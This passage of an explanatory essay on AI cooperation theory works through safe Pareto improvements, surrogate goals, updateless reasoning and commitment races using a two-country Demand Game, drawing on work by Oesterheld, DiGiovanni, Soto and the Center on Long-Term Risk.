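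But this doesn't guarantee foreknowledge independence. The second agent might have demanded 80% only because it expected renegotiation to prevent the worst outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues' players choose the programs that maximise their expected payoffs given their beliefs, and these can include beliefs about whether the other side will renegotiate. With p = 1/3 and e = 1/2, as above, Aliceland's options are worth:

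| Aliceland's default program | Without renegotiation | With renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Yields | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Demands | 1/3 | 1 |

Adding renegotiation doesn't make Aliceland worse off in either row, consistent with DiGiovanni and colleagues' result. But that result applies to comparisons between programs with the same default. If Aliceland can also choose its default, it switches from yielding to demanding.

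Participation independence is also harder to establish when the players cannot read each other's programs, because a player then has to verify how the other side would have bargained if it had refused the SPI. The Center suggests that surrogate goals might make this easier. A developer could give an AI system a surrogate goal and leave all the bargaining to it, so the other side would only have to check the change of goal. It is also an open question whether this would work and which bargaining decisions the developer would have to leave to the system.

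### The justification gap

The discussion so far concerns how an SPI affects the default. In the post *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld asks why players should compare an SPI with the default at all. As the Center on Long-Term Risk summarises the problem, an SPI may be better for everyone than a particular set of default strategies, but the players could also use strategies that are neither defaults nor SPIs on them.

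Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof only compares each strategy for the original game with its own improved version, so it doesn't show that the improved version of one strategy is better than a different strategy.

For example, Aliceland's parliament could order its commission to demand the desert with the army whatever happens. If Bobbesia yields in response, Aliceland gets 2, whereas an SPI on the randomised default gives it at most 17/16 on average. Aliceland therefore can't choose between the SPI and the order just by knowing that the SPI improves on that default.

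This affects the selection problem because each default allows a different set of SPIs. The table extends the example to four defaults and shows what each country can expect under the efficient SPIs, which range from replacing war with (2, 0) to replacing it with (0, 2).

| Default | Expected payoffs by default | Chance of war by default | Aliceland's payoff with an SPI | Bobbesia's payoff with an SPI |
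|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each demands with probability 1/4 | 3/4, 3/4 | 1/16 | 15/16 to 17/16 | 15/16 to 17/16 |
| Aliceland always demands, Bobbesia demands with probability 1/4 | 3/4, −3/4 | 1/4 | 3/2 to 2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Both always demand | −3, −3 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Aliceland demands, Bobbesia yields | 2, 0 | 0 | 2 (no SPI available) | 0 (no SPI available) |

Without an SPI, Aliceland expects 3/4 in both of the first two rows, so it loses nothing by always demanding as long as Bobbesia doesn't react. With an SPI, Aliceland does much better in the second row. It would rather have the second default with Bobbesia's favourite SPI, worth 3/2, than the first default with its own favourite SPI, worth 17/16. The countries therefore have more reason to argue about the default than about which SPI to apply to it.

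A fair rule for choosing the SPI doesn't remove this conflict. In the second row, the even SPI adds 1 to each country's expected payoff, so the egalitarian rule selects it. Aliceland then expects 7/4 and Bobbesia expects 1/4. The gains are equal, but the rule measures them from a default that already favours Aliceland.

### Two ways to close the gap

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two responses to Oesterheld's problem. One is to find a change that is an SPI for any set of original programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues aim to do this, and their definition requires that the change make no player worse off under any combination of programs in the original set. If Aliceland is considering an order to make its demand whatever happens, it can add renegotiation to that order too, so it no longer has to choose between the SPI and the order.

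This answers the objection that some other commitment might be better than the SPI, provided the players can add renegotiation to that commitment without the other side punishing them for it. But the players still have to choose which program to start from, and Aliceland can still choose the order to demand because it expects renegotiation to make a clash less damaging. The Center also treats the incentive to adopt such an SPI as a separate question from Oesterheld's. A player may hesitate to offer a change that would benefit everyone whatever their original programs were, because the other side might bargain harder in response.

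Oesterheld calls another possible solution "decision factorization". The Center quotes his advice to "first adopt surrogate goals and only then decide whether to make other commitments". A player would decide whether to adopt the surrogate goal separately from its later bargaining decisions, instead of comparing every combination of the two.

In the Demand Game, the parliaments might first hand all further decisions to bodies that value a clash of leaders at −3. These bodies would then appoint the commissions and decide whether to order them to demand the desert. They would have no reason to be bolder than before, because they would consider a clash as bad as a war. They would give an unconditional order to demand only if they would have given the same order with war at stake.

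The Center makes a similar point about foreknowledge independence. The order of commitments matters because if an agent adopts a surrogate goal first, whoever then sets its demands has a stake in the threats that follow. Someone who sets the demands before the agent adopts the goal knows that the threats will target something they don't care about.

Separating the decisions may be difficult in practice, because a player's plan to adopt a surrogate goal can affect its other decisions long before it adopts the goal. Oesterheld gives the example of instructing an AI to manage his resources in 20 years' time. He writes that it would be a problem if knowing he would use surrogate goals led him to make many decisions differently in the meantime, such as how to train his AI systems. To prevent this, he would have to make those decisions as if he had no such plan, and the other side would need some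 reason to believe that he had done so.

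## Updateless reasoning and early commitment

Someone who makes decisions as if they had no plan to use surrogate goals is choosing not to act on something they know. Updateless reasoning generalises this. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from an earlier standpoint and keeps to it after learning more. If that standpoint is early enough, the agent doesn't yet know which SPI will favour it, so it might have no reason to hold out for a particular one.

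Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) responds to people who expect superintelligent AI systems to avoid bargaining problems by reasoning updatelessly. Soto introduces the idea with the Counterfactual Mugging thought experiment. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask the agent for $100 and offer nothing in return. If it lands tails, they work out whether the agent would have paid after heads, and give it $1,000 if so.

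Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. An agent that takes the result into account therefore refuses, while an updateless agent still uses its prior, the probabilities it had before the toss, and pays.

An ordinary agent could secure the same $450 by signing a binding contract before the toss. The updateless agent needs neither a contract nor advance warning, because after the toss it does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. It also doesn't have to fix its action in advance. An updateless parliament could choose the policy "always demand the desert" or the policy "accept any efficient SPI that Bobbesia names". DiGiovanni counts the decision to reason updatelessly as a commitment, but it commits the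 agent to a way of choosing policies and doesn't determine which SPI to name.

### From not knowing one's side to a shared SPI

The argument for choosing an SPI in this way is that before an agent knows which side of a conflict it will be on, it favours a policy that serves both sides, and that agents that reason like this choose similar policies and so name the same SPI.

The argument works well in the example used to compare bargaining rules, where conflict gives each player 0 and the frontier runs from (0, 4) through (4, 3) to (6, 0). An agent with an equal chance of being either player values (4, 3) at 3.5, (6, 0) at 3 and (0, 4) at 2. If the two players' payoffs are comparable, it chooses (4, 3), and so does any other agent with the same prior.

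In the Demand Game, the argument doesn't single out an SPI. Replacing war with any of (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) is worth 1 on average to an agent with an equal chance of being either country, so the agent only cares that both countries name the same replacement. Two exact copies with the same information would break the tie the same way, but two agents built by different people might not.

A slight difference in the prior also breaks the tie. An agent that gives itself a 51% chance of being Aliceland values (2, 0) at 1.02 and (1, 1) at 1, so it prefers the SPI that favours Aliceland.

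Most parties to a conflict know much more than this. Aliceland's parliament was never unsure which country it governed. It could imagine not knowing, but updateless reasoning alone gives it no reason to do so. In Counterfactual Mugging, the agent pays after heads because it also wanted the $1,000 after tails. As Soto explains, an updateless agent can cooperate with the versions of itself that saw a different result because they care about each other's worlds. Bobbesia has different goals from Aliceland, so Aliceland would need to reason as if it did not yet have its own goals. Soto describes many possible agents between those that update on everything and those that update on nothing, and the theory doesn't determine which information an agent should ignore.

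Uncertainty about one's side is more realistic for an agent that expects many disputes and will sometimes be in Aliceland's position and sometimes in Bobbesia's. But its policy can depend on its position. It could plan to name (2, 0) as Aliceland and (0, 2) as Bobbesia. Let c be the probability that the other side follows the same policy as the agent, whichever policy that is, and suppose that the other side otherwise accepts any efficient SPI. When there would have been war, naming its own favourite is worth

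−3c + 2(1 − c) = 2 − 5c

to the agent, and naming (1, 1) is worth 1. The self-serving policy is better if c is below 1/5. Not knowing its side therefore doesn't make the agent even-handed unless it also thinks the other side is likely enough to reason as it does.

### Two agents with different priors

Soto objects that updateless agents with different priors may choose very different policies and fail to coordinate, much like players with different ideas of fairness. In the example with (4, 3) and (6, 0), an agent whose prior probability of being Player 1 is p values (4, 3) at 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p and (6, 0) at 6p, so it prefers (6, 0) if p is above 3/5.

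Suppose agent X thinks the two positions are equally likely, while agent Y gives itself a two-thirds chance of being Player 1. Each assumes the other will name the same replacement as it does.

| Replacement for conflict | Value to X before it knows its position | Value to Y before it knows its position |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| (6, 0) | 3 | 4 |

X commits to (4, 3) and Y commits to (6, 0). When they meet, their renegotiation programs find no match and return to the default, so both get 0.

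This happens whichever player each agent turns out to be. If Y is Player 1, each agent insists on the option that is better for itself. If Y is Player 2, Y insists on an outcome that gives it nothing, while X refuses an outcome that would give it 6. Each would now gladly accept the other's proposal, but both keep to the policy that looked best earlier.

Soto knows of no convincing argument that most superintelligences would have priors that let them coordinate, and thinks they are unlikely even to adopt the same degree of updatelessness. Greater intelligence may not solve the problem, because agents that are better at finding ways to cooperate may also be better at finding ways to get a larger share. Similarly, a Go player who improves will find it easier to beat a human, but not a copy of themselves.

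### The race to commit first

Even agents that agree about the situation may each want to commit to their favourite SPI before the other does. This is an example of what Daniel Kokotajlo named the commitment races problem. An agent that waits to see what the other does can avoid a clash, but the other can exploit its caution.

For example, suppose Aliceland can either commit to (2, 0) at once or wait to see what Bobbesia names. Aliceland thinks there is a 10% chance that Bobbesia will insist on (0, 2), and that Bobbesia will otherwise accept anything. In cases where there would have been war, committing at once is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, because Aliceland can give way if Bobbesia insists.

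But Bobbesia might realise that Aliceland is waiting and therefore insist on (0, 2). If Aliceland thinks the chance of this is above 1/6, it does better by committing immediately. Bobbesia can reason the same way, and if both immediately commit to their own favourites, the war goes ahead.

Thinking about an opponent can be as risky for an agent as observing it. Soto points out that an agent can learn about its opponent's strategy just by considering the opponent's incentives, and that the opponent may predict how the agent will respond to what it learns. The agent may therefore decide to commit while its opinions are still vague.

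DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may have made this demand before either learns of the other's. They could promise to back down if their demands are incompatible, but each might fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

Yudkowsky disputes this in a comment on Soto's post. He argues that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted. In his view, information could harm it only if another agent punished it for learning, and the other agent would lose by doing so.

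Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn, and says the post exaggerated in describing them as scared of information. The difficulty is deciding which information should affect one's actions. Aliceland can avoid a clash by letting its choice depend on what Bobbesia names, but then Bobbesia can exploit Aliceland. Ignoring what Bobbesia names prevents this exploitation but risks war. Soto argues that no rule gives the right answer for every set of beliefs, so agents with different priors will decide differently.

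Another commenter doubts that updateless agents can race at all. When such an agent calculates its decision, it is only discovering what it was always going to do, so neither agent decides first. Soto replies that the agents don't know the result in advance, so one of them can stop calculating early and act on a rough guess about the other. That agent in effect moves first, but after less thought.

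A third proposal is that an agent should update on the results of its own calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still pays in Counterfactual Mugging. Soto objects that other agents may not follow the same rule. If Bobbesia commits before thinking and Aliceland works this out, Aliceland's best response is to give way.

It is unclear which kind of agent would do better in the long run. Soto likens early commitment to a risky bet because it works well against cautious opponents but badly against others who have also committed. Agents that keep updating avoid these losses but may lose much of what they have to opponents who exploit them.

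### Making early demands unprofitable

If early demands brought no advantage, nobody would have a reason to race to make them. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends Yudkowsky's method of accepting unfair offers only some of the time. The post applies this method even to an opponent whose behaviour is completely fixed. If Bobbesia follows this policy, it treats Aliceland's commitment to (2, 0) like any other request for (2, 0), and sometimes refuses.

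A commenter objects that a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car. If so, agents have an incentive to make themselves look like boulders. A reply distinguishes boulders that nobody sent from those someone sent in the hope that drivers would swerve. An agent should swerve for the first kind, because refusing would deter nobody.

It may be hard to tell whether a commitment was made to get a better SPI. Suppose Aliceland's constitution forbids it to give up any part of the desert. If Aliceland adopted this rule long before anyone thought about SPIs, Bobbesia can't deter its adoption, so it does best to accept (2, 0). If Aliceland adopted the rule to get a better SPI, Bobbesia should sometimes refuse. Aliceland would like Bobbesia to believe that the rule is old and has nothing to do with bargaining.

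A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk raises a more general problem. The target of a threat wants to commit to resisting and the threatener wants to commit to threatening, each so that the other has to adapt. Their positions are symmetric, and being updateless doesn't determine which of them should give way. The commenter adds that cooperation among targets, or something else, might favour the targets, but that other factors might favour the threateners.

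DiGiovanni makes a related argument in the comments on the research agenda, in reply to someone who expected such policies to solve the problem. Threatening an agent known to follow such a policy may be irrational, but a threatener may already have committed itself because it expected the agent to follow a different policy.

The Demand Game shows how confident Aliceland must be before the policy deters it. Suppose Aliceland has to commit before it can read Bobbesia's program. Let b be the probability it gives to Bobbesia accepting (2, 0) only at a rate a, and suppose that Bobbesia otherwise accepts every efficient SPI. Compared with war, (2, 0) is worth 5 to Aliceland and (1, 1) is worth 4. Demanding (2, 0) is therefore better if

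5(1 − b) + 5ab > 4,

which means that b is below 1/(5(1 − a)).

| Rate at which Bobbesia accepts (2, 0) | Aliceland is deterred if b is above | Share of would-be wars that go ahead if Aliceland demands (2, 0) anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 4/5 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/5 | All |

A rate of 3/4 is low enough to deter an opponent that knows about it, but Aliceland will still demand (2, 0) if it is only 70% sure that Bobbesia uses the policy. Bobbesia can deter a less certain opponent by refusing more often, but then more wars go ahead if Aliceland has already committed.

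### Averaging over who moves first

The ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, is a bargaining solution that treats both players as equally likely to have committed first. In its basic form, it applies to games with payments. The first player fixes a strategy and pays the other just enough to cooperate with it. The second player then proposes the plan with the highest total payoff, guarantees the first player what it would have kept, and takes the rest. Player 1's average over the two orders is

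R₁ = ½M + ½(S₁ − S₂),

where M is the highest possible total and Sᵢ is the most that player i can keep by moving first.

In the armed Demand Game, M is 2. If Aliceland commits to demanding the desert, Bobbesia's best response is to yield and get 0, so Aliceland keeps 2. Bobbesia can do the same when it moves first, so each country's ROSE value is 1.

If war gave Bobbesia −10 instead of −3, Bobbesia would still get 0 by yielding to a demand, so the ROSE values wouldn't change. The older cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value also starts by splitting the highest total equally, but then adjusts the shares by how well each player would do if both tried to maximise their lead over the other. It gives (1, 1) in the original game and (2, 0) when war is worse for Bobbesia, so it rewards Aliceland for being able to do more harm.

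Another version covers bargaining without payments. It uses the most that each player could get without leaving the other worse off than in a conflict. In the example with (4, 3), these maximums are 6 for Player 1 and 4 for Player 2. A point on the frontier is a ROSE point if a straight line touches the frontier there without cutting through it, and the point is halfway between where the line reaches Player 1's maximum and where it reaches Player 2's.

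Three points in the example meet this condition: (3, 3.25), (4, 3) and (4⅔, 2). Each gives both players at least as much as the (3, 2) they would expect from tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite outcome. But Player 1 prefers the last point and Player 2 prefers the first, so the players still have to choose among them.

The three ROSE points have the advantage that they don't move if conflict becomes worse. By contrast, if Player 2 finds a way to make Player 1 lose 10 from conflict, the point selected by the Nash rule moves from (4, 3) to (3, 3.25), in Player 2's favour.

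This resistance to threats is limited, because a player can still gain by making every response except giving in bad for the other side, although the gain depends on what the player gets from the threat, not on how much harm it could do. One suggestion for choosing among several ROSE points is to bargain over them by the same method, repeating until little remains in dispute. Nobody has proved that this works in general. It also requires both players to accept the method, and an agent that has already committed to (6, 0) has no reason to do so.

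### Committing to a set or leaving room to revise

Agents X and Y failed to agree because each had committed to a single replacement. Suppose each announces a set of acceptable improvements instead, as DiGiovanni and colleagues propose. X accepts any improvement worth at most 4 to Player 1 and at most 3 to Player 2. Y accepts any improvement worth at most 6 to Player 1 and nothing to Player 2. The best outcome in both sets is (4, 0), which the players can produce with a lottery that picks (6, 0) two thirds of the time and conflict otherwise.

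Player 1 now gets 4 instead of 0, but Player 2 still gets nothing. They would reach (4, 3) if Y had included it in its set. Y had a reason to include it, since its prior gave (4, 3) a value of 3.67 and conflict a value of 0. With a conditional set, Y could include (4, 3) without giving up (6, 0) against an agent that would have accepted (6, 0).

The agents could also leave room to revise their commitments, but this works only if their revisions are compatible. If each drops its own proposal and adopts the other's, X names (6, 0), Y names (4, 3), and they fail again. If each instead adds the other's proposal to its own, both accept both replacements, and a shared rule can choose between them.

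But a player who is willing to revise can be exploited. Suppose Y is Player 1 and knows that X will accept whatever Y insists on. Y then has no reason to add (4, 3), so X gets nothing. X could agree to revise only when the disagreement comes from different priors, but it would then have to work out why Y was insisting on (6, 0).

Researchers have explored a form of this idea called open-minded updatelessness, in which an agent keeps to its earlier standpoint but can take account of possibilities it hadn't thought of at the time. Soto thinks this doesn't remove the trade-off between learning and bargaining power, but may help identify partial commitments that are likely to be beneficial. A commenter replies that if an agent knows a specific reason why staying open-minded would be harmful, the approach itself can justify stopping, and that if it knows of no such reason, assuming openness will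 do harm seems arbitrary.

Some information may also be safe for almost any agent to learn. Soto suggests that if people saw a new AI system about to make a naive commitment, they could first teach it this kind of information, and gives SPIs as an example. Learning that SPIs exist is probably safer than waiting to learn which one the other side wants. Knowing that something could replace war gives Bobbesia another option, although expecting an SPI may change its original demands.
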